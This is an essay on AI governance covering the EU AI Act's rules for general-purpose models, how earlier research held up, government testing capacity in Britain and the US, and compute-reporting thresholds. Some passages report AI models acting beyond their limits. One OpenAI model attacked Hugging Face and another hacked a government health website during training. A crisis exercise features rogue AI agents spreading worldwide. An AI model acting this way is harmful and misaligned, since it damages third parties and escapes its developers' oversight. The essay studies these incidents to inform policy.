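Uuk describes the Slovenian text as the earliest hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. That description is generous, since the text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), stated that selling or using a general-purpose system should not trigger any of the Act's requirements. Edwards objected that this exempted the large suppliers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, welcomed the new article because regulating general AI was at last under discussion. The post proved right, as the next presidency could replace the exemption with duties once general-purpose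 AI had its own article.

France did so six months later. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records that the new text deleted the Slovenian article and gave developers part of the responsibility for high-risk uses. Ten European software associations protested that this departed from the Act's original purpose and would hurt open-source developers. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution also warned that it would endanger open-source work without making AI much safer to use. The Czech presidency then postponed the decision on how the duties would apply. Under its compromise, described in the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the Commission would decide this after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment.

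The Council adopted this position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared. Open Future reports that the Council's provisions on general-purpose AI had not changed since late September, so ChatGPT did not prompt them. People often credit ChatGPT with the Act's rules on general-purpose AI. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead drafter at the Commission, does so in an interview with Samila in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, but he is mistaken about the Council.

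Mazzini's account fits the Parliament better. Its lead committees had published a draft report in 2022 with no amendments on general-purpose AI, although another committee had proposed a few limited duties. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the position added safety and transparency rules for foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* gives the definition, which does not mention an intended purpose and covers models that learn from broad data at scale and that people can adapt to many tasks.

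France, Germany, Italy and Spain resisted parts of the Parliament's position that autumn. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, count general-purpose AI among the most contested subjects of the talks, which ended on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. Negotiators settled on two tiers, which the Commission had suggested in October. They then needed a quick way to tell an ordinary model from one that posed a "systemic risk" to society. Mazzini told Samila that training compute was the only somewhat clear criterion they had, and that a US executive order from the same autumn strongly influenced the choice. The negotiators set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and let the Commission change it or designate other models.

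The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties that now apply to every general-purpose model. The developer must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Developers who publish a model openly are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, secure them against attack and report serious incidents. The recruitment firm in the example still can't inspect the training data, but it is entitled to a description of what the model can and can't do.

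### Did the law adapt or did lawmakers rush it?

Uuk thinks the history shows that European institutions adapted well to a technological shift. Mazzini now disagrees. In *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, Silicon Continent, a blog that opposes the Act, reports on his September 2025 interview with the Swiss newspaper NZZ. He described "enormous time pressure" and apocalyptic warnings after ChatGPT, and complained that lawmakers added new rules to a nearly finished law instead of starting a separate process. They also left the old risk categories unchanged. He now doubts that governments should regulate AI technology at all.

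Neither man is neutral, since Uuk helped shape the provisions and Mazzini is defending the design that others altered. The texts support part of each account. Governments had accepted by the autumn of 2022 that developers should have some duties, so the gap was already known before ChatGPT. But the Council had left the content of those duties for later, and negotiators settled most of it in the twelve months after ChatGPT. Researchers who had worked on general-purpose AI since 2021 had already identified the problem. They had much less to offer on where to draw the line between the tiers, which is probably why negotiators borrowed a number from the Americans.

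Timing helped a great deal. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023) calls it fortunate that ChatGPT arrived while the Parliament was still deliberating. The Act took 37 months from proposal to final approval, and ChatGPT was released in the twentieth month. If OpenAI had released it in the summer of 2024, the Act would probably have contained little more than the Council's promise of later rules. The warning of August 2021 would still have been correct, but it might have had almost no effect.

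The purpose-based categories are still law, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postpones the duties for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amended dates in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* delay the main group of these duties until December 2027. The rules on general-purpose models, which were added after the Commission's original design, have applied since August 2025, more than two years earlier. The European Commission blamed the delay on missing technical standards and on governments that were slow to appoint their national authorities, so it doesn't mean that classing AI by purpose was a mistake for hiring tools.

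### Six other pieces of work

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI reasoned that nobody can take back a published model, so a delay would give researchers useful time to study misuse. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published a replica. OpenAI's own review, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019), found no strong evidence of misuse.

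Critics concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2. The company soon changed its method, keeping GPT-3 on its own computers and selling access. The question of when to publish a model came up again in 2023, after Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers and someone leaked it within about a week. That year Irene Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 review, published *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which describes six levels of access from fully closed to fully open. OpenAI had forecast misuse too early, but it had raised the right questions about release.

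**Comprehensive AI Services.** Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) challenged the assumption that advanced AI would be a single agent with its own goals. He expected general ability to come from a growing collection of specialised services, including some that develop others. OpenAI announced GPT-2 a month later. In a 2023 retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated, but that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well.

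That is partly convincing. Companies sell AI as a service that carries out bounded tasks, and people use AI to build AI. But one model now performs thousands of those tasks, and since 2024 developers have been training models to act as agents on long tasks. These agents fit his picture less well than the chatbots of 2023 did. A regulator who had planned to inspect each service separately would have made the same mistake as the Commission.

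Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) asked what AI might become technically, how states and companies would compete over it, and what good governance would look like. It assumed that AI could transform society but didn't depend on any particular technique, so almost nothing in it turned out to be wrong when large language models arrived. Researchers still work on most of its questions. But a list of questions gives a ministry nothing to adopt. Dafoe's 2020 essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* offers the defence that research also produces experts whom decision-makers trust, and that these experts may matter more than the papers when an important decision comes.

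**The Windfall Clause.** O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, for example those above 1% of the world's economic output. That threshold would have been about a trillion dollars in 2022, more than six times Saudi Aramco's profit in a record year. No leading company adopted the clause. Its premise, that one company might earn that much, has been neither confirmed nor refuted. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit, has since taken up the broader aim of sharing the gains from AI.

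**Chip supply chains.** Between 2019 and 2021, Saif Khan and others at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mapped who makes advanced chips and the machines that produce them. They found that the US, the Netherlands and Japan dominated the most important equipment, and recommended that the three coordinate their export controls. The US tightened its controls in October 2022, and the other two countries tightened theirs the next year. Khan had by then joined the National Security Council staff, and CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had also worked in the White House. The research was clearly useful to the people who wrote the controls, whether or not the controls were wise.

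In 2021 Anderljung and Carlier collected project ideas for junior researchers from colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The ideas fared very differently. Two of them, treating cloud companies as a point of control and letting people use a model without giving them a copy of it, became active areas of research once large models were expensive to train and companies sold access to them. Historical projects, such as studying how nuclear strategists influenced US policy in the early Cold War, are as relevant as they were in 2021, but language models gave researchers no new reason to start them.

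### What the survivors have in common

| Work | Premise about AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Draft AI Act | Each system has a purpose that its provider can state | Overtaken for general models, kept for specific uses |
| Comprehensive AI Services | General ability comes from many specialised systems | Partly overtaken |
| GPT-2 staged release | Delaying publication buys useful time | Dormant, then revived in 2023 |
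| Windfall Clause | One company may earn more than 1% of world output | Dormant, then partly revived |
| Dafoe's agenda | AI may transform society, by whatever technique | Still in use |
| CSET's chip research | Advanced AI needs scarce chips | Still in use |
| Anderljung and Carlier's list | Differs from idea to idea | Partly still in use, mainly the ideas on computing power and access |

Of the four works at the bottom of the table, which mostly concern inputs or institutions, three are still in use, compared with none of the three above them. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that research on inputs and institutions lasts, while research on what AI systems will look like doesn't. A possible reason is that chips, companies and governments change more slowly than software.

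Seven cases are weak evidence, however. If three survivors were picked at random from the seven, all three would come from that group of four about 11% of the time. If the AI Act also counts as a survivor, which is reasonable for a law in force, a result at least this favourable to inputs and institutions would occur by chance 37% of the time. Even these figures overstate the evidence for the theory, because anyone who sorts the works today already knows how they turned out.

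CSET's success also depended on a premise about technology. If someone had found a way to train powerful models on ordinary laptops, research on chip supply would have been overtaken too. But CSET's success was only partly luck, because its researchers relied on a trend that anyone could check. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) had reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. The Future of Life Institute similarly relied on a product that was already on sale, while the Commission's drafters relied on what most AI products had been like up to then.

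The AI Act partly follows an approach that may be easier to copy, in which lawmakers write broad principles and leave the details to a strong, expert institution. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, argued for this approach in a November 2023 commentary, reasoning that a law's goals usually stay the same while the means of achieving them go out of date. According to a Council of the EU note from late 2023, the new rules on models needed central oversight. The resulting AI Office can revise technical details without a new law. Uuk reports that nearly a thousand stakeholders helped to draft its code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply.

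Flexible rules also have drawbacks. Silicon Continent criticizes the hundreds of pages of guidelines and templates that bind nobody and make the law harder to understand. Mazzini pointed out to Samila that EU law also limits flexibility, because the legislature must decide the essential elements itself. A drafter in 2021 could have left the definition of a large model to an agency, but probably not the decision whether to regulate models.

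The table also omits how the work helped the people who produced it. Uuk's organisation lost the argument in 2021, when the Slovenian presidency exempted general-purpose AI, but he later helped shape the final rules. Jade Leung, a co-author of the Windfall Clause, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Safety Institute. Anderljung led *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an influential proposal for rules on the most capable models. Work that looked wasted may have trained the people who wrote later rules and proposals, as Dafoe's essay would suggest. But these are the careers that went well, and talented people might have reached similar posts without this work.

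### The same mistake since 2024

The rules that replaced the purpose-based approach are based on the premise that a model becomes the public's concern when a company puts it on the market. Gstrein and colleagues note that the Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping. This seemed harmless in 2023, because companies sold their best models soon after finishing them.

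In an early explosion, a company would instead use its best model for AI research, perhaps for months, before selling it or without ever selling it. Much of the danger would come from a model that had never reached the market, and most of the Act's duties might not apply to it. Researchers have already pointed this out, as they did with the gap of 2021. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, warned that companies could use highly capable systems internally with very little outside oversight. This time the Act is already law, so closing the gap would probably mean amending it.

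## Government capacity as a candidate for robust work

The drafters of the AI Act didn't foresee that a company might keep its best model for its own research. Legislators will probably go on making mistakes like this, so governments also need people who notice when the technology has changed and can respond. *Government capacity* is the ability to understand advanced AI and act on that understanding. In practice it consists of:

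- technical staff who can work with AI models themselves;
- the power and skill to test those models;
- a system for reporting incidents;
- legal protection for whistleblowers, the employees who warn of dangers;
- emergency plans that officials have rehearsed;
- officials who can use AI in their own jobs.

People who disagree about timelines often agree about this list. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a September 2025 discussion at the US Capitol among about 80 people from government, industry and research. Their estimates of when AGI would arrive varied widely, but they agreed strongly on "no-regrets" steps such as independent testing and contingency plans. This is only mild evidence that the steps would work, because people who think AI needs little attention from government probably stayed away.

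### Four groups of policies

In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should rely mainly on *resilience*, which means preparing so that accidents and attacks do less damage when they come. They doubt that regulators can identify most of AI's risks before people start using a system. Lawsuits after the event work better, but it is often unclear who caused the harm. They sort resilience policies into four groups:

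| Purpose | Examples | If AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Build the means to make policy and defend against attacks | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government, AI literacy | Still helps |
| Protect against particular harms | Early-warning systems, incident reports, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers | Still helps |
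| Spread power and access widely | Competition, open model releases, AI for defenders, several competing regulators | May make AI harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with very different expectations can agree on the first three groups, which they call no-regret. Most elements of government capacity are in the second and third.

A crisis exercise shows why they treat the fourth as an exception. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet members whose government had backed FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. At first the officials could pressure its developer, but they lost that leverage when an equally capable open model with few safeguards appeared. The designers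 wrote this twist into the exercise, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't show how likely it is.

### Three of the measures in three scenarios

The no-regret claim covers dozens of policies, and some depend on the scenario more than others.

| | Early explosion | Steady progress | Slow spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical experts in government | Useful if they are already in post and can see unreleased models | Very useful, with years to learn and revise the rules | Useful, mostly inside the regulators of hospitals, banks and transport |
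| Incident reports | Useful if someone can act on them within days | Very useful as the record grows | Very useful, sector by sector |
| Whistleblower protection | Possibly the best source of warning | Useful | Useful if it also covers firms that use AI |

Experts take a long time to recruit. At a House hearing described in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that people who can test AI models can easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested hiring them for limited "tours of duty". A government that starts recruiting at the first sign of an explosion will probably fill few posts in time. If AI spreads slowly, the difficulty is deciding where to place the experts. An expert at a central AI institute would probably never have seen the faulty sepsis tool, but one at a health regulator might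 have.

Incident reports are most useful when there are enough of them to reveal a pattern, so they are more useful in the slower scenarios. In an early intelligence explosion, a single report could be decisive, but only if companies have to report what happens during training and internal testing as well as what happens to customers.

Whistleblower protection looks most useful in an early intelligence explosion, where the other two look weakest. Employees may then be the only people who both see the decisive events and would tell a government. The law costs little and needs no large agency, although someone has to receive the warning and understand it.

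So all three pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test, since they at least do no harm in any scenario. To pass RAND's stricter test, they would have to exist before the explosion starts and cover models that companies haven't released.

It is harder to say whether officials should use AI more. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law, apparently because nobody had tested it properly. But they also think governments can be too slow to adopt AI, which leaves people to ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare. Buying secure access to good models for civil servants makes sense in every scenario. Launching AI services for the public quickly mostly makes sense if someone has time to test them.

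### Britain and the United States in 2026

Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, long before the models it tested in 2026 existed. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, or roughly £1 per UK resident. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets $10 million. Estimates put AISI's funding at between almost six and about eight times CAISI's.

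The best evidence that the British money was well spent comes from the AI companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none that CAISI found. The lists don't show how much harm these vulnerabilities would have done, and the companies decided what to include. But AISI clearly had the staff and access to find vulnerabilities that the developers thought worth recording, and its budget is small enough that preventing a few attacks on hospitals or banks would justify it.

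CAISI had expertise. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Some were of unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do.

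CAISI lacked influence. In April the White House removed its new director after four days. In June officials including the National Cyber Director told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The government also imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable and delayed GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the restricted model a few days before it went offline, but the results had little effect on a decision that came out of a struggle among the president's advisers.

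By November the centre had been renamed to include "Super Intelligence" and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, 2026). Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The government finalised its voluntary framework for testing models in August, but the framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

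The incidents of 2026 tested a different part of government capacity, the ability to examine models during development. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* adds that an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health website during training, and that Anthropic's models were also involved in security incidents during testing. Institutes that check a finished model shortly before its release will usually be too late to prevent such incidents, so they would need access while the company is still training the model and testing it internally.

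The British government responded about three months after OpenAI's disclosure with a Budget that gave AISI another £120 million, close to two years' spending at the old rate. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents. Most of the new AI safety money is suited to emergencies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs and industry, research that would matter more if AI spreads slowly.

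The US Congress moved more slowly. A bill to establish CAISI in law would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to provide that much because he couldn't yet tell what the centre would require.

Britain had an advantage because it already had an institute to expand. But the new agentic unit still has to hire people, and three months could be a large part of an early explosion. The EU's record is too short to add much, since its AI Office could not begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

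### Deciding in advance what to do

If testing finds a dangerous model, a government still has to decide what to do. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm, and that nobody knows how the main actors would behave if prevention failed. Companies have little reason to fix this, because a company that prepares for emergencies pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit, and because vague plans leave it more room to bargain with regulators.

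Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a climate disaster. When they don't know how much they must pay in total, contributions collapse, even though everyone would prefer to cooperate. AI companies and governments may be in a similar position, because they disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and can't tell what the others intend.

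Other fields have arrangements for this. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report possible health emergencies within a set time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about what to call an accident while it is happening. Mengesha's registry of if-then plans is meant to do something similar for AI before there has been a disaster to learn from.

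Good plans could earn a company government contracts or access to publicly owned computing power. Companies might also put up a bond, which they would lose if their own trigger was met and they failed to act. Mengesha thinks a basic version needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans, and that one country could start it alone.

Mengesha admits that companies might file impressive plans they can't carry out, that industry or officials might influence which scenarios the registry covers, and that having many plans on file might make everyone overconfident. The bond is also weak because someone has to establish that its trigger was met, and if only the company can test its model, the company decides whether it loses its money. A registry therefore depends on independent testing capacity and can't replace it.

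RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises give some idea of which decisions governments could make in advance. In each exercise, participants play senior US officials and have two hours to respond to an AI crisis. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world.

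The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to shut down networks. Doing both would be very hard, so they wanted the means to identify an attacker quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening defences for critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

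Smith and colleagues call these steps "no-regret" to mean that they suit any attacker in a single crisis. But nobody tested them against different timelines, and the exercise was set only 12 to 18 months ahead. Some could also be very expensive. The players asked what emergency measures would do to the economy and which systems they should disconnect first. Both questions became practical on 22 October 2026, when governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

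The European officials lacked something more basic, an agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of what its model could do. Shamir and colleagues list agreed thresholds and independent technical capacity among the priorities that emerged.

Exercises like these are better at revealing missing plans than at proving that a plan would work. About two thirds of the 50 players in the Robot Insurgency runs were analysts rather than current or former officials. AISI helped develop the European exercises, so it isn't neutral about the finding that governments need more independent testing. Still, two sets of players on different continents noticed much the same gaps, and writing an agreed threshold takes so little effort that this evidence seems enough to justify it.

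### Too slow, easily cut or badly used

Even good government capacity can fail if leaders ignore it. In the imaginary choice between three projects, reporting and government expertise were worth 5 points in a fast takeoff, and emergency plans became the better choice under Savage's rule once that value fell below 3. If the expertise is useful in a fast takeoff only when leaders act on what the experts find, the chance that they do must be at least 60% to keep the value from falling below 3. Britain might meet that threshold, since AISI works closely with other agencies and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. It is hard to believe that the US would have met it in the summer of 2026.

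Establishing CAISI in law would make it harder to abolish, though a president could still ignore it. A legal duty to publish its findings, with exceptions for dangerous details, would help more, because Congress and the public could then see when a decision contradicted the evidence. Whistleblower protection is more secure than either because it needs almost no budget and doesn't depend on a director who could be dismissed.

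Spreading capacity across several bodies also protects it. When CAISI stopped publishing, AISI was still testing the same American models. This supports having several regulators, a policy from Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth group. The Capitol roundtable produced the opposite suggestion, a single hub for AI risks modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. A government can do both by having several bodies test models and one coordinate during an emergency. But AISI is only a partial safeguard for Americans, because it has no power to demand access and US export controls on models could one day shut out foreign testers.

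A capable government can also do more damage if it misjudges where AI is heading, because it has the means to enforce the wrong policy. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises a Canadian workshop that matched responses to possible futures. Governments should promote adoption if AI progress stalls, but cooperate to prevent anyone from building superintelligence if progress leads towards one that nobody can control.

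Haste adds to this danger. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), reporting on another *Infinite Potential* scenario, found that players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action that bypassed the government's usual procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, worry about a permanent expansion of the state's power over what people may build and publish. An office that tests models, for example, could easily start licensing them.

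But a lack of technical capacity doesn't necessarily restrain a government. The US restricted Mythos and Fable although CAISI, its testing centre, had little say, so a weaker CAISI would have made the decision less informed without preventing it. The objection applies more strongly to powers to stop or seize things than to the means of finding things out. Emergency powers should therefore expire unless the legislature renews them, while testing and incident reports are reasonably safe to make permanent.

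Government capacity holds up best when it already exists before a crisis and doesn't depend on one official's goodwill. Examples include whistleblower laws, testing teams in more than one country with access to unreleased models, and short emergency plans that officials have practised. Some defences would help even if AI plays no part in the crisis. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) list better biological surveillance among the capabilities proposed in an exercise about AI and biological threats, and it would also detect a natural pandemic. An agency founded after the first warning would fail in an early intelligence explosion, as would AI literacy programmes, but both could be well worth having if progress is slow.

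A small research team can help with most of the quicker measures. By the summer of 2027 it could draft a threshold for declaring an AI emergency, a form for reporting incidents during training, and a list of who may order what. Officials could then test these drafts in a two-hour exercise, and the team can rewrite any that officials find confusing within a week.

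## Compute reporting as a candidate no-regret measure

A government testing team needs to know which companies are building models worth testing. Many researchers therefore want developers to report their use of *compute*, the processing power used to build or run AI. They often call this a no-regret measure, meaning it would be worth doing however AI develops. The EU and three US states now have laws that use compute to decide which developers must report, so we can check the claim against real rules.

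### Why governments can count compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues compare compute with data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see, whereas chips are physical objects whose production is controlled by a handful of companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. Large data centres also need big grid connections and are visible in satellite photographs.

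The amount of compute is fairly easy to work out. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter of the model and each *token* (a word or part of one) in the training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might reach 40% of that in practice, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. A company has to plan a run that large, so its managers know about it months ahead.

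*Compute visibility* is a government's ability to know who is using large amounts of compute for AI, and for what. Reports from developers are one way to get it. Cloud providers could also report on their customers, and chip makers on their sales.

### The rules in December 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the closest the US has come to compute visibility. It required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, including planned runs, and about the security and safety testing of the resulting model. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the threshold for these clusters as 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast networking. A cluster at that threshold,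 running at full speed, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised a rule for regular reports.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Negotiators chose this threshold hurriedly in late 2023. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

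California's SB 53 returned to the American figure of 10²⁶. Its strictest rules cover only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Center for Data Innovation. New York's RAISE Act originally set a $100 million minimum for the cost of compute and covered *distilled* models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's answers. In March 2026 New York dropped both provisions and adopted California's wording. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, developers must add up the compute from original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or major modification.

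| Rule | Line | What developers must report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Training runs, model security, safety tests, large clusters | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Crossing the line, training compute, serious incidents | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, model reports, incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
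| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, but incidents within 72 hours; large developers must register | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* adds that Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time as New York's law, includes similar requirements and independent audits. The state laws use compute to decide who must report, but a company can comply with California's or New York's without disclosing how many chips it runs or what it uses them for. The laws therefore give officials much less information about compute than the 2023 order was meant to provide.

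The federal government has tried to override state AI laws but hasn't yet done so by statute. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to sue states. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that treats conflicting state laws as already invalid. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists these moves and the objection that neither the president nor an agency has the power to override state laws.

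Congress may settle the matter, probably in the states' favour. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have replaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Lori Trahan, one of its two lead authors, revised it to leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) found that none of the three serious bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January.

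### Are reports cheap?

The premises of the no-regret argument are that reports are cheap, that they inform every later policy, and that nobody can produce them after the fact.

Reports are cheap for the largest developers, who already count operations when they plan their budgets, but the paperwork costs more than the count. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, complained that inconsistent state requirements are especially expensive for small businesses. Under the laws in the table, the revenue test spares small developers most of this cost, and a single form accepted by every state would reduce it for everyone else.

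If progress is steady or AI spreads slowly, reporting costs will rise unless legislators raise the compute threshold. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029. By the late 2030s, a fixed threshold might cover hundreds of organisations that nobody had in mind in 2023.

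In an early explosion, few companies would file reports, but a leak would be far more serious. A list of the largest clusters, with notes on who holds the best models and how they protect them, would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service choosing targets. Sastry and colleagues also warn about risks to privacy and commercial secrets. If a government can't keep this information secure, it should collect less of it.

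### Do they inform every later policy?

If AI progress is steady, ten years of figures would show officials whether AI development was concentrating in fewer companies and how much electricity it needed. Two countries negotiating a limit on AI development could start from an agreed baseline.

The figures would be much less useful if AI spreads slowly. In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, so the pace of development isn't directly relevant. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or what will happen to them, such as criminal risk scores and predictions of child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. None of these systems would come near a compute threshold, yet they affect people's liberty and families.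 A health or welfare regulator would learn almost nothing from a register of large training runs, although a competition authority might learn something.

In a software-driven early explosion, officials applying current rules would identify the right companies but collect the wrong information. Suppose a company uses 300,000 H100 chips for research over a year. At 40% of full speed, the chips perform 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for 1,000 experiments of 3 × 10²⁴ operations each. Together these experiments use 30 times the American compute threshold, but each uses only 3% of it. The company would still count as a frontier developer if its main model had crossed the threshold. But officials who knew only how much compute was used to train that model would not know that the company was running the experiments, or that thousands of copies of the model were designing them.

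This problem already exists. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than the final training of models it released. Epoch also concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model, because OpenAI had gotten better returns from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model. For a while, an official who ranked OpenAI's models by training compute would have put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, though Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again.

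### Could a government get the information later?

Companies keep records of their training runs, which a legislature or court could order them to hand over. Outsiders can also reconstruct a good deal from chip sales, power use and published details, as Epoch does. A government that starts asking in 2030 could recover some of the history it missed. If AI spreads slowly, that would usually be enough.

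It is harder to trace chips later. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, had smuggled restricted chips. In November 2026 the department restricted trade with the company, and Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. A register dating from the first sales would have given investigators records to check, though a smuggler could still have lied.

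In an early explosion, the premise is almost entirely true, because officials need advance notice. If a company tells them in June that it will start an enormous training run in August, they have two months to arrange tests. Obtaining the records in October would not recover that time.

| Premise | Early explosion | Steady progress | Slow spread |
|---|---|---|---|
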